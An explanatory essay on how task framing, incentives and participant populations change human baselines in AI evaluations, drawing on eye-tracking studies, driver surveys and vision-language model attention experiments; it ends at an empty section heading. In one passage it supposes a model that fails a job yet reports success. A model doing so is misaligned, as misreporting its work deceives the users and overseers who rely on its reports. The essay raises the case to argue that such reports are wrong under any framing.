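# How Task Framing Changes the Correct Human Baseline in Alignment Evaluations

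## Human baselines and the task they come from

A human baseline is a measurement of what people do on a test, which researchers use as the standard for an AI model. Claims that a model is "near human" or "superhuman" usually rely on one. The measurement depends on the task the people were doing, and people can do quite different tasks with the same test items.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on 960 questions about images. In one condition, people saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and they got 66.9% right. In another, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, and they got 81.0% right. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 72.4% on the same questions, which is better than people in the first condition and worse than people in the second. Both human scores came from the same hundred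 online participants, who each answered some questions under every condition and were paid $14 an hour throughout.

Both human baselines are valid. The lower one measures what people take in at a glance, and the higher one measures how well they answer when they know what to look for. Whether the model beats people depends on which baseline it is compared with.

### Why alignment evaluations use people

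HumanVQA tests ability, while an alignment evaluation mostly tests whether a model behaves the way its developers, its users or the public would want. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, separates a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it will tend to do). Alignment evaluations are mainly meant to measure propensities.

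*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) presents a benchmark of 904 scenarios in six categories, including honesty, manipulation and corrigibility (roughly, whether a model accepts correction from the people in charge of it). The scenarios give the model conflicting instructions and simulated tools, and they escalate over several turns, because a model's conduct under pressure may differ from what it claims it would do. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in all such evaluations, the evaluator has to infer the property of interest from a finite record of interactions produced under one specified protocol.

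Alignment evaluations use people as the standard mainly because much of what they cover has no answer key, unlike an arithmetic test. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that for questions about moral permissibility, social appropriateness or humor, a model should be compared with the spread of answers people give, not scored against a single fixed label. They also distinguish human-level performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which means showing similar patterns of answers, doubts and errors, and a model can have either without the other.

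Their evidence comes from re-testing 30 items from each of nine existing benchmarks with 117 participants. On average, people agreed with the benchmark's own label 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about supportive language, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% that guessing would give. For example, that benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but participants gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. These results are a good reason to ask people instead of trusting whoever wrote the labels. However, some of the disagreement may come from the answer format, because participants moved sliders while the benchmark items are multiple choice.

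*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes a benchmark built on stored preference labels and points out that researchers could collect human labels once and reuse them for every later model. Reuse saves a lot of money, but it also makes it easy to forget what question the labelers were answering.

### Reference behavior, task framing and mismatch

An evaluation's reference behavior is the behavior it treats as correct or desirable for a given input and task. A human baseline is one possible source of that reference.

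Task framing is everything that tells the person or model what the task is: the instruction, the role, the stated purpose, the order of the questions and the response format. By this definition, only part of the 14-point HumanVQA gap is a framing effect. With unlimited time in both cases, people were 81.0% accurate when they read the question before seeing the image and 75.8% accurate when they read it after. The rest of the gap comes from the longer viewing time, a test condition that falls outside this definition. Changing either the framing or the test conditions can make a comparison unfair.

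A baseline mismatch is a comparison in which the people and the model in effect had different tasks, though the two tasks often look the same on paper. In ARC, a set of puzzles, the solver must work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. Melanie Mitchell notes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a write-up of her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, that people see the colors, while the successful AI systems receive arrays of digits that stand for colors, such as 1 for blue and 2 for red. The choice of digits is supposed to be arbitrary. But when her group gave models a simpler version of the puzzles and asked them to state the rule they had found, Google's Gemini gave one that nobody looking at colors could have come up with, because it relied on numerical properties of the digits.

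*CogArena*, a benchmark that runs AI agents through psychology experiments, has a more ordinary mismatch. The human scores for its visual recognition task come from an earlier study that used photographs, while the agents see images with a more regular structure, which are probably easier. *CogArena* (2026) acknowledges this in an appendix, adds that it makes the agents' scores on that task look too good, and describes a plan to collect new human data on its own platform.

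Evaluators need a matched comparison, in which people and the model face equivalent tasks even if the wording or materials differ. Giving both the same materials is a sensible default. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, called for careful same-task comparisons, and Burnell and colleagues want people to work with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools as the AI system. But identical materials can still produce unequal tasks. The models Mitchell describes do badly on ARC when they get the grids as pictures, partly because they misjudge things like a grid's dimensions, so a strictly identical test would measure their visual perception along with their reasoning. Whether two tasks are equivalent is a judgment call that someone has to defend.

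### What drivers do, what they approve of and what the law requires

Asking "what would a person do here?" is different from asking "what would a person say is right here?", and both differ from looking up the rule. These give three kinds of reference:

- A behavioral reference comes from what people actually do.
- A judgment reference comes from what people say is right or acceptable.
- A rule reference comes from a written rule, a policy or a developer's specification.

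Driving shows how much people's behavior can differ from what others approve of. *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports the answers of about 2,700 American drivers to an annual survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. The table gives the share who said they had done each thing at least once in the past 30 days, next to the share who said people important to them would disapprove of it.

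| Behavior | Did it in the past 30 days | Say people important to them would disapprove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 48% | 83% |
| Reading a text or email while driving | 38% | 94% |
| Running a light that had just turned red | 28% | 95% |
| Driving while struggling to keep their eyes open | 20% | 98% |
| Driving after drinking, possibly over the legal limit | 7% | 97% |

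The left-hand column is only an approximate reference for behavior, since it depends on drivers being honest and counts those who drove that fast at least once, not those who usually do. Only about 13% said they drove that fast on freeways fairly often or regularly.

Section 22349 of the California Vehicle Code sets a general maximum of 65 miles per hour on highways, with some exceptions but no allowance for going slightly over. *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups in which many participants treated about 10 mph over the limit as acceptable. A self-driving car that holds 75 on an empty California freeway with a 65 limit therefore breaks the law but is just about acceptable by the focus groups' standard, and about half of drivers admit to having exceeded a limit by more than that within the past month. An evaluation that reports "the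 car speeds" uses the law as its baseline, while one that reports "the car drives like a person" uses human drivers, whether or not its designers noticed they were making a choice.

Regulators have had to choose a human baseline for a real system. In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because a feature of its driver-assistance software could take them through all-way stops without stopping. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) reports that the feature worked only at very low speed with no relevant traffic or pedestrians nearby, and that it appeared to violate state laws requiring a complete stop. Many human drivers also roll through stop signs. In the AAA survey, only 17% of respondents said that other drivers in their neighborhood always stop completely. The recall letter from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Vehicle May Fail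 to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), cites the risk of a crash. The remedy was to switch the feature off, which held the software to a full stop rather than to what drivers usually do.

In other cases the references are similar. Almost everyone expects others to disapprove of drunk driving, few people report doing it, and the law forbids it, so an evaluator could use any of the three and reach much the same verdict. The choice matters most for behaviors like speeding, which many people do even though they expect others to disapprove.

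The exact question also matters within a single kind of reference. In the same survey, 83% expected disapproval of driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway, but only 48% called it very or extremely dangerous. Including "moderately dangerous" raises the second figure to about 82%, so the gap depends largely on the cut-off. A designer who wants a human judgment on speeding still has to decide which judgment to ask for.

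### Who the people are and what they stand to gain

Framing isn't the only thing that moves a baseline. Two others are easy to confuse with it.

The baseline depends partly on which people are sampled. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and design experiments, instead recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to its tasks and uses the best human attempt on each task as the expert baseline. These two groups would produce different scores on the same test with the same instructions. Drivers also vary. Steinbach and colleagues sort them into five mindsets, from "strict compliance advocates" (21%) to "autonomy-first drivers" (16%), and a speed baseline from the first group would not predict how fast the second group drives.

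The other is incentives, meaning what people gain or lose by their answers. Drivers in the same research typically expected police enforcement to begin 10 to 12 mph over the limit, and many set their speed accordingly. The same driver on the same trip will probably slow down if there is a patrol car on the shoulder. In a laboratory, the equivalent is pay. Participants on a flat hourly rate have little reason to check a hard answer twice, but a bonus for each correct answer gives them one.

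In practice, incentives, framing and population are hard to separate. A bonus for accuracy is an incentive, but it also changes the framing, because participants learn that the experimenter cares about accuracy. *TasteVal* paid its experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they started, so the money also changed what they knew, which is closer to a change of population. Researchers can separate the effects by holding two of the three fixed and varying the third. HumanVQA comes close to this by varying question order while keeping the participants and pay the same, so its 5-point difference is hard to attribute to anything else.

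### The reference depends on the input and the task

The reference depends on both the input and the task, so a human baseline reported without its task is incomplete. If x is the input (an image, a question, a stretch of freeway) and t is the task, the reference is r(x, t), and a human baseline estimates it for one particular t. An evaluator who publishes only "people score 81%" has left out t, and readers can't recover it from the test items. Vision scientists have worked with a version of this idea at least since Alfred Yarbus showed, in work published in English in 1967, that people move their eyes differently over the same picture when given different instructions.

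Reporting standards have begun to cover how human baselines are measured. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological evaluations, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, the time they had, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has a similar item, which covers who the humans were, the conditions they worked under, and what makes their results comparable to the AI's.

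Correct behavior doesn't always change with the framing. For some inputs, r(x, t) is the same for every t. A drunk person shouldn't drive home, even if they are late or a friend has asked them to. The same is plausibly true of some of the conduct that alignment evaluations test. For example, a model that has failed at a job shouldn't report success, whether the prompt casts it as an assistant or as a salesman.

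People may still behave differently across those framings. If they distort the truth slightly more often when playing the salesman, a behavioral baseline will accurately record the change, but the right answer will stay the same.

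## How the viewer's task changes where people look

Eye movements are a good way to study r(x, t) because researchers can keep the picture the same, change only the instruction, and measure where people look several times a second.

People have to choose where to look because they see fine detail only near the point where their eyes are resting. *The Changing Landscape* (Williams and Castelhano, 2019) puts this sharp area at about 2 degrees across, roughly the width of a thumb held at arm's length. During a fixation, which typically lasts 100 to 400 milliseconds, the eye rests on one spot and takes in detail. It then jumps to another spot in a movement called a saccade. People make three or four saccades a second and take in very little while the eye is moving, according to *Predicting Cognitive State from Eye Movements* (Henderson, Shinkareva and colleagues, 2013).

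People look closely at only a small part of a picture, and which part depends partly on what they want to know. Cronin, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Eye Movements in Real-World Scene Photographs*, recorded the eye movements of 100 students as they looked at photographs for 12 seconds each. The students made about 33 fixations per photograph, but the areas they saw sharply around those fixations added up to only about 13% of the picture.

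### Yarbus's experiment

Yarbus used a painting by Ilya Repin, *They Did Not Expect Him* (also known as *Unexpected Visitor*), in which a revolutionary returning from exile walks in on his family. One observer looked at it seven times, for three minutes each time, with a day or two between viewings. The first time, the observer had no question to answer. After that, Yarbus gave a different instruction before each viewing:

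- estimate the family's material circumstances
- give the ages of the people
- guess what the family had been doing before the visitor arrived
- remember the clothes people were wearing
- remember where the people and objects were
- estimate how long the visitor had been away

The observer looked almost exclusively at faces when giving the ages, and over nearly the whole painting when remembering positions. When asked what the family had been doing, the observer spent more time looking at the furniture, especially the tabletop, a sensible place to look for signs of an interrupted activity. Yarbus also recorded seven people who looked at the painting without instructions, and where they looked varied less from person to person than where the single observer looked varied from one instruction to the next.

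*Looking at Buswell's pictures* (Wade, 2020) describes an earlier example from a 1935 book by the psychologist Guy Buswell. He had one observer look at a picture of the Chicago Tribune Tower, first with no directions and then to find a person looking out of a window. The observer's fixations changed in both location and duration. Buswell also gave people a page of text meant to interest them in particular parts of a picture. They looked at the picture for longer after reading, but the effect on where they looked was inconclusive.

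Yarbus's result was weak evidence about people in general. It came from one person, who looked at one painting for 21 minutes with a device attached to the eye and the head held nearly still.

### The replications

DeAngelus and Pelz repeated Yarbus's experiment in 2009 with 17 observers, who could move their heads and stop looking whenever they finished. Most viewings lasted about a tenth of Yarbus's three minutes. The instructions still clearly changed where people looked, but some of the differences were much less dramatic than those Yarbus published.

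Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka published a much larger replication, *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, in May 2026. They recorded the eye movements of 144 people, mostly students, who did all seven of Yarbus's tasks with no time limit. They divided the painting into seven regions (the visitor, the mother, the wife, the children, the maid, the furniture and the background) and measured the share of viewing time people spent on each. The table compares some of their results with the earlier ones.

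| Task | 144 viewers, 2026 | Earlier viewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look carefully, with no question | About 33% of the time on the background | Yarbus: nearly the whole painting. DeAngelus and Pelz: almost no time on the background |
| Guess what the family had been doing | About 30% on the children and 15% on the furniture | DeAngelus and Pelz: about 50% on the furniture |
| Remember where people and objects were | 24% on the background | Yarbus: nearly the whole painting |
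| Estimate how long the visitor had been away | More than 50% on the visitor | Yarbus: fairly even between the visitor, the mother and the children |

Across all seven tasks, people spent an average of about 20% of their viewing time on the visitor, so the question about his absence more than doubled that share. People almost completely ignored the furniture when they were judging ages, remembering clothes or estimating how long the visitor had been away.

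All three studies found that viewers concentrate on the people for those three tasks and spread their gaze more widely for the others, but they agree much less on the percentages. Fačevicová and colleagues suggest that the furniture percentages differ because the children sit right next to the tabletop and each team drew the boundary in a different place. The difference in the background percentages for the no-question task has no obvious explanation.

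The task in which people look at the visitor most depends on whether looking time is measured as a share of the total or in seconds. People spent the largest share of their time looking at him when estimating how long he had been away, but the most seconds when giving everyone's ages, because they took longer over that task.

One weakness of the 2026 study is that everyone did the tasks in the same order. The question about the absence always came on the seventh viewing, and people who have already seen the room six times have less reason to look around. The logic puzzles between viewings were meant to limit this effect, but they may not have been enough. When Cronin and colleagues had people do two viewing tasks in a row, the order affected almost every measure, so they analyzed only the first task each person did.

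### Measures that hardly change

Some features of gaze are much less sensitive to the task than location is. The usual reference is a 2009 experiment by Castelhano, Mack and Henderson, which Cronin and colleagues describe in detail. Twenty people looked at photographs of scenes, either searching for a particular object or memorizing the scene. The memorizers looked at 66% of the other objects the researchers had marked, and the searchers at 53%. Memorizers also stayed longer on their first visit to one of those objects, 439 milliseconds against 348. They stayed longer because they made more fixations on the object before moving on, while the average fixation was about equally long in both tasks. An evaluator who measured only the average fixation length would have concluded that the task made no difference.

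A later experiment by Mills and colleagues compared four tasks and did find differences in average fixation duration. Both experiments were small, with 12 to 14 people per task in Mills's.

Cronin and colleagues then ran a larger comparison, with 50 people memorizing scenes and 50 judging how attractive the scenes were. Although the instructions were plainly different, none of the averages differed reliably. The two groups looked at about the same share of three marked objects in each photograph, 48% and 50%. They differed only in finer measures. For example, memorizers' first few fixations were longer, and among the longest tenth of fixations the gap was around 20 milliseconds or more. Three randomly chosen objects per photograph are a coarse measure of location, so the groups may still have looked at different things elsewhere in the scene.

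Fixation duration may depend on the task, but recent papers disagree on the direction of the effect. Cronin and colleagues say that people who are searching make shorter fixations and shorter jumps than people doing other tasks. Backhaus, Engbert and colleagues (2020), in *Task-dependence in scene perception*, expected shorter fixations and longer jumps. According to the literature summary in *Differential effects of free viewing and goal-directed search on visual attention*, fixations are longer and jumps are shorter in goal-directed tasks than in free viewing. Part of the disagreement is probably because "search" covers tasks as different as finding a tiny letter in a photograph and counting animals.

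### Can you tell the task from the gaze?

If instructions strongly affect where people look, it should be possible to infer what someone was asked to do from a record of their eye movements. This is a harder test than comparing averages, because the inference has to work for a single person looking at a single picture.

Greene, Liu and Wolfe (2012) tried to identify viewers' tasks from their eye movements and failed. Their observers looked at photographs for 10 seconds each while doing one of four tasks: memorizing the picture, deciding which decade it came from, judging how well the people in it knew each other, or judging how wealthy they were (listed in Borji, Lennartz and Pomplun, 2015). From the eye-movement records, a classifier (a program that learns to sort records into categories) could identify the picture and the observer at better than chance, but not the task. Human judges couldn't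 identify the task from the records either, and giving observers a full minute with each picture didn't help.

Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, reanalyzed the same data and correctly identified the viewer's task from eye movements 34% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They also recorded the eye movements of 21 observers looking at 15 scenes under Yarbus's seven instructions, and identified the instruction 24% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

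The studies differed mainly in their analysis. Greene and colleagues used fairly simple classifiers on summary figures, such as the number of fixations, their average duration and the share of the picture they covered. Borji and Itti used different features and boosting, which combines many weak rules into a stronger one. Another reanalysis, *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis*, also succeeded with more powerful algorithms. Haji-Abolhassani and Clark repeated the experiment and succeeded by modeling the sequence in which people moved their eyes around the picture, which is lost in averages.

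So Greene's data did contain information about the task, but not much. A classifier that is right 34% of the time is still wrong about two times in three. Other studies have done a lot better:

| What the classifier had to tell apart | Correct | By guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greene's four tasks, reanalyzed by Borji and Itti | 34% | 25% |
| Yarbus's seven tasks, on 15 scenes | 24% | 14% |
| Yarbus's seven tasks, on Repin's painting only | 52% to 54% | 14% |
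| Searching or memorizing, on photographs | 80% to 83% | 50% |

Fačevicová and colleagues, in the third row, got 51.7% from the shares of viewing time and 54.4% from the times in seconds. Using a single painting probably made classification easier, because a classifier can learn that viewers who look at the visitor for a long time were asked about his absence, a rule that would not work for any other picture. The fixed task order may also have helped, since viewing times were short in the last task.

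The last row comes from Henderson and colleagues, who trained a separate classifier for each of 12 participants. The classifiers used only the timing and number of fixations and the length of the jumps between them, not where people looked. A classifier can combine several weak differences, including differences in spread, that a comparison of averages would miss. This could explain how the classifiers told searching from memorizing even though average fixation duration is the same for both. The two tasks were also very different, since the searchers were hunting for a small letter hidden in the photograph, whereas Greene's four tasks all give the viewer a reason to look over the people and their surroundings.

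The classifier's mistakes on Repin's painting also make sense. It often mistook viewers who were remembering clothes for viewers who were judging ages, since both tasks require looking closely at the figures. It also confused the task of estimating the family's circumstances with the tasks of looking carefully and remembering positions. When two tasks are confused like this, a baseline collected under one instruction might work reasonably well for the other, at least for the share of time spent on each region.

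Greene still thinks the task matters a great deal, and *Task-Conditioned Gaze Prediction from Language-Based Scene Semantics* (Greene and Hansen, 2026) describes gaze in real environments as "profoundly task-driven". The researchers had people describe images in different ways and trained a model on each kind of description to predict where viewers would look. Descriptions about getting around best predicted the gaze of people walking around a campus pond, while descriptions of objects worked best for people searching photographs for objects. The two groups differed in more than their task, since one was outdoors and the other was looking at a screen. These findings are consistent with the 2012 paper, which questioned whether anyone could infer the task from a record of someone's eye movements, not whether the task affects where people look.

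### Free viewing is a task too

Free viewing is an eye-tracking condition in which people look at an image without being told to find or judge anything specific. Backhaus and colleagues doubt that it is the neutral, task-free case researchers have often taken it to be. They think it more likely that participants pick a task for themselves and that researchers don't know which one.

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2025), in *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding*, tried to find out what task people take on when they view images freely. They showed the same images to four groups of 50 people. One group viewed freely, while the others described the scene, counted objects or searched for an object. They then mapped where each group looked and correlated the maps, with 1 meaning identical patterns. Free viewers' maps correlated 0.54 with describers' maps, 0.42 with counters'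 and 0.32 with searchers'. In a further analysis with smaller groups, free viewers resembled describers (0.40) almost as much as they resembled other free viewers (about 0.46).

The researchers also measured how much each object contributed to the meaning of a scene by deleting it and checking how much people's descriptions changed. In one of their illustrations, someone is changing the batteries in a TV remote. A bright blue sheet of paper stands out most, but only deleting things like the remote changes the description. In the test images, free viewers looked more often at the objects that mattered to the description than at the ones that stood out. The researchers conclude that understanding the scene is an important default task for free viewers. Their images may exaggerate this effect a little, because they were built in pairs so that a small change, such as swapping one object, would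 greatly alter what was going on. Such pictures probably invite people to work out the story more than an ordinary street scene does.

Where people look by default can probably change with the setting. In the 2026 replication of Yarbus, even when participants had no question to answer, they were first told to look carefully, and they already knew that the study was about visual attention and logical thinking.

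The task behind a human baseline can be unclear even for a well-known benchmark. The MIT300 data set contains eye movements from 39 people who saw 300 images for three seconds each, and researchers use it to rank models that predict where people look. The MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark lists the MIT300 task as free viewing, but *Task Instruction Affects Eye Movements Toward Low Salient Items* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original investigators told people to memorize the images. Both descriptions could be partly right if, for example, the investigators asked people to look freely but warned them of a memory test.

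In an experiment with 96 scenes, Zhao and colleagues found that people who were memorizing the scenes made 13% more fixations on inconspicuous objects than free viewers did, and spent 42% longer looking at them. A model could therefore lose points for correctly predicting free viewing if the benchmark's human data came from people who were memorizing.

Free viewing can still be a useful baseline. *Evaluating the contributions of top-down and bottom-up processing on eye movements* defends it for displays in which meaning hardly varies. The study used drawings of turtles on a beach, and the turtles differed in features such as color and contrast but not in what they were. When there is little to interpret, viewers' own goals have less influence on where they look. When images do have a story, researchers can give everyone the same goal. Backhaus and colleagues asked people to guess the country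 or the time of day in a photograph, a task they expected to resemble free viewing but with the same focus for everyone.

### Matching a model to the right task

Koehler, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *What do saliency models predict?*, tested what happens when researchers judge one kind of model against people doing different tasks. A saliency model takes an image and marks the regions likely to catch the eye, based on things like contrast in color and brightness. Researchers had often tested such models against free viewing. Koehler and colleagues took 800 photographs and compared three models with people doing four tasks:

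- clicking on the part of the image that stood out most
- viewing freely
- deciding whether the most eye-catching thing was in the left or right half
- deciding whether a named object was present

A hundred people did the clicking task. The other three tasks used eye tracking, with each image shown for two seconds. The data that Eckstein (2020) later posted cover 19 to 22 observers for each of these three tasks, but *Scanpath modeling and classification with hidden Markov models*, which reuses the data, reports 158 participants in total. The two figures would be consistent if each person saw only some of the images.

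All three models predicted the clicks better than they predicted free viewing. The models were built to find what stands out, and the people who clicked had been asked what stands out. One measure, described in Bylinskii's (2014) slides on the study, was the share of clicks or fixations that landed in the five regions a model rated highest. This share was higher for the clicks than for any of the eye-tracking tasks.

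Part of that gap may come from how people responded. A click is one deliberate choice, while two seconds of viewing produces several fixations, some of them made in passing as the eyes move toward something else. The comparison between free viewing and the left-or-right task is cleaner, because both used eye tracking on the same photographs. The models did better on the left-or-right task than on free viewing by at least one measure, the distance from people's fixations to the nearest region the model had marked. But people behaved fairly similarly in those two tasks, so the difference shouldn't be overstated.

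The order of the models was more stable than their scores. The same model came first in every task, although second place depended on the measure. Any of the four baselines would have been enough to pick the best of the three models, but how well the models appeared to predict what people look at depended on which baseline was used.

The task also changed how similarly people looked at an image. Koehler and colleagues found that observers' eye movements varied least when they were looking for a named object, and most in free viewing and the left-or-right task. With Repin's painting, however, viewers divided their time most similarly when they had no question to answer, and least similarly when they were estimating the visitor's absence. Part of this difference may come from the measures, which aren't the same. The one used for the painting is sensitive to regions that some people barely glance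 at. Another plausible reason is that a specific question makes people look more alike only if it also tells them where to look. A named object is in one place, while someone estimating the absence could study the visitor's face, his coat or the family's reaction.

### What carries over to other behavior

Instructions can change the human baseline, so researchers who compare human fixations with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, need to know what question the people were answering. The same should hold well beyond eye movements, because people can't attend closely to everything in other tasks either. For example, someone checking a long chatbot conversation for rudeness will probably read it differently from someone checking it for false claims.

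The size of the effect varies widely even within vision, from no reliable difference in the averages between memorizing a scene and judging its attractiveness, to more than doubling the time spent looking at one figure in a painting. With no typical size to go by, it isn't safe to assume that the effect on flattery or honesty is as large as in Yarbus's drawings or as small as in Greene's data. Most people are also unaware of how often their eyes move, whereas someone deciding whether to tell the truth can notice the new framing and choose to answer the same way. An evaluator therefore has to measure the effect for the behavior in question.

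An evaluator has only a behavioral reference for gaze. Fačevicová and colleagues acknowledge that Yarbus's tasks set no standard for where or how long people should look. An evaluator testing honesty could instead use a judgment or rule reference.

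## What happens to a similarity score when the tasks differ

Studies that compare a model's attention with people's usually report a single score, such as a correlation of 0.5 or "89% of the human level". That score depends on the tasks given to the people and to the model. When researchers have data for more than one task, they can calculate how much the score drops when the two tasks don't match.

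### From fixations to a score

The calculation has four steps:

1. Turn people's fixations into a map. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Target-absent Human Attention*, put a 1 at every point where someone fixated and a 0 everywhere else, then blurred the result so that each fixation became a soft spot about the size of the area people see sharply. The finished map is brightest where people looked most.
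2. Get a map from the model. Researchers can ask the model to point at places in the image, or they can read out its attention weights, the numbers inside the model that set how much each part of the image counts as it produces text.
3. Correlate the two maps.
4. Divide the correlation by the human ceiling, which is how well people agree with each other on the same task.

The usual measure in step 3 is the Pearson correlation. If A_i and B_i are the brightness of the two maps at point i, and Ā and B̄ are their average brightness, then

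r = Σ(A_i − Ā)(B_i − B̄) / √[Σ(A_i − Ā)² × Σ(B_i − B̄)²]

A value of 1 means the two maps have the same pattern, and 0 means knowing where one is bright doesn't help predict where the other is bright. Some researchers instead use a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the points from brightest to darkest.

The method used in step 2 can change the score a lot. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried both methods on two VLMs, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it (Qwen and Gemma from here on). Gemma's map correlated 0.43 with people's when Gemma pointed at the places it would look while memorizing a scene, and 0.13 when Zhang built the map from Gemma's attention weights. Scores from the two methods therefore can't be compared, even for the same model and the same people.

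### How high is the human ceiling?

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) calculated the ceiling by correlating the maps of every pair of participants who saw the same image and averaging the results. The ceiling was 0.272 for one task and 0.248 for another. The best model tested correlated 0.243 with people on the first task, or 89% of the ceiling.

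This kind of ceiling is low, so "89% of the ceiling" shouldn't be read as "89% of the way to perfect". A map of one person's gaze over a few seconds is patchy, so two people's maps correlate weakly even if both people were drawn to much the same things. A model that captured only what people have in common would agree with each person better than a second person does. If we make the crude assumption that each map is a shared pattern plus independent noise, the correlation between one person's map and the shared pattern is the square root of the correlation between two people's maps. Here that is √0.272, or about 0.52, so the best model got less than half of what was possible.

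Chen and colleagues set the ceiling with a stricter method. They pooled the fixations of half their participants into a map, used it to predict the other half's fixations, and averaged the scores over ten random splits. Models can exceed this ceiling too. One they trained on people viewing images without a search target scored 0.588 on that task, against a ceiling of 0.456.

The ceiling also changes with the task. In the same data, it was 0.661 when people searched for an object that was in the picture and 0.433 when they searched for one that wasn't. This makes sense, since people searching for the same stop sign will mostly end up looking at it. A raw correlation of 0.5 would be a mediocre score in the first case and a very good one in the second.

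### Scoring every pairing of tasks

Let S(a, b) be the similarity between a model doing task a and people doing task b. The comparison is matched when a and b are the same. The mismatch loss is the amount of similarity that disappears when the model's task stays the same and the human data come from a different one:

mismatch loss = S(a, a) − S(a, b)

Zhang's experiment used 4,887 photographs of everyday scenes and human data from two public datasets, with ten viewers in each. In one dataset, people searched each image for a named object, such as a clock or a sink, and answered whether it was there. In the other, a separate group looked at the same images for five seconds each without a target (labeled "free viewing" in the dataset).

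Zhang gave the models a prompt for each task. The two prompts asked for answers in the same format and differed only in the goal. Each model answered 20 times per image, and Zhang kept the first five points of each answer. The table shows the average correlations with people's maps.

| Model's task | People's task | Qwen, object present | Gemma, object present | Qwen, object absent | Gemma, object absent |
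| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Search | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Search | Free view | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Free view | Free view | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Free view | Search | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Suppose an evaluator has only the free-view human data and tests Qwen on the images that contain the object. Qwen scores 0.48 with the free-view prompt and 0.15 with the search prompt. The evaluator would naturally conclude that telling Qwen to search makes it much less human-like.

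That conclusion reverses when Qwen is compared with people who were searching. It scores 0.35 with the free-view prompt and 0.73 with the search prompt, so the search instruction roughly doubles its similarity score. Qwen's answers are the same in both analyses, and only the human data differ.

Much of the gap between Qwen's scores of 0.73 for searchers and 0.48 for free viewers is probably due to searchers agreeing with each other more, so the scores don't show that Qwen is better at imitating searchers. Zhang doesn't report a human ceiling, but the ceilings that Chen and colleagues calculated for the same two datasets differ by a similar proportion (0.661 and 0.456). Dividing Zhang's scores by those ceilings wouldn't be valid, because the two studies made their maps differently.

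### What the mismatch loss measures

Qwen's mismatch loss is 0.73 − 0.15 = 0.58 when it searches and 0.48 − 0.35 = 0.13 when it views freely. Gemma's losses are 0.54 and 0.12. Both models therefore lose much more when their search maps are compared with free viewers than when their free-view maps are compared with searchers. A likely reason is that a search map has one bright spot, on the object, and misses everything else that free viewers look at, while a free-view map covers most of the prominent things in the picture, often including the object that searchers were looking for.

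Each loss also depends on the ceilings, because it compares the model with two different sets of human data, and one set may be easier to predict. A model whose responses did not depend on its instructions could still show a large positive loss on the task where people are more predictable.

Adding the two losses solves this problem. If a model produces the same map whatever the instruction, then S(search, search) equals S(free, search), and S(free, free) equals S(search, free). One loss is then the negative of the other, so they add up to zero. The sum is 0.71 for Qwen and 0.66 for Gemma, so both models' maps shift with the instruction, and on balance they shift the way people's do.

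Zhang also tested this image by image. For each scene, Zhang subtracted the free-view map from the search map, once for the model and once for people, and correlated the two differences. A positive correlation means that changing the task tends to raise and lower the model's map in the same regions as people's. The correlation averaged 0.53 for Qwen and 0.49 for Gemma when the object was present, and was positive for about 99% of images.

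### When the object isn't there

Some of the high search scores may have little to do with human-like attention. If a stop sign is in the picture, people look at it, and a model that can recognize stop signs points to it. Zhang's search prompt told the models to point to the object if it was clearly visible.

The images without the object are a better test, because the model has to work out where the object might be. The people who built the search dataset chose scenes where the object would fit, such as a kitchen without a sink, so that viewers couldn't rule it out at a glance. One image shows a buffet table without a bottle. Qwen's written reasoning suggests looking behind a stack of plates, since drinks are often kept near the serving area.

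Both models still matched people better when the tasks were the same. Qwen's losses were 0.26 for search and 0.13 for free viewing, and Gemma's were 0.18 and 0.15. The image-by-image correlations fell to 0.31 and 0.25 but were still positive for 92% of images with Qwen and 87% with Gemma.

Free-view data still lead to the wrong conclusion in this control, though less dramatically. An evaluator who compared Qwen only with free-viewing humans would see its score drop from 0.48 to 0.19 when it was told to search. With human data matched to each task, Qwen scores 0.45 for search and 0.48 for free viewing, so the gap nearly closes but does not reverse. The human ceilings for the two tasks are also nearly equal, which suggests that Qwen resembles people about equally well in both.

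A map also doesn't record the order in which people looked. In the search task, Zhang found that the order of the models' points matched the order of people's fixations barely better than shuffled points would. Qwen often concluded that the object was absent before listing places where it could have been, whereas a person has to look around to find out. So even the matched scores only support a claim about where the model points, not about how it searches.

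### The hidden memory test

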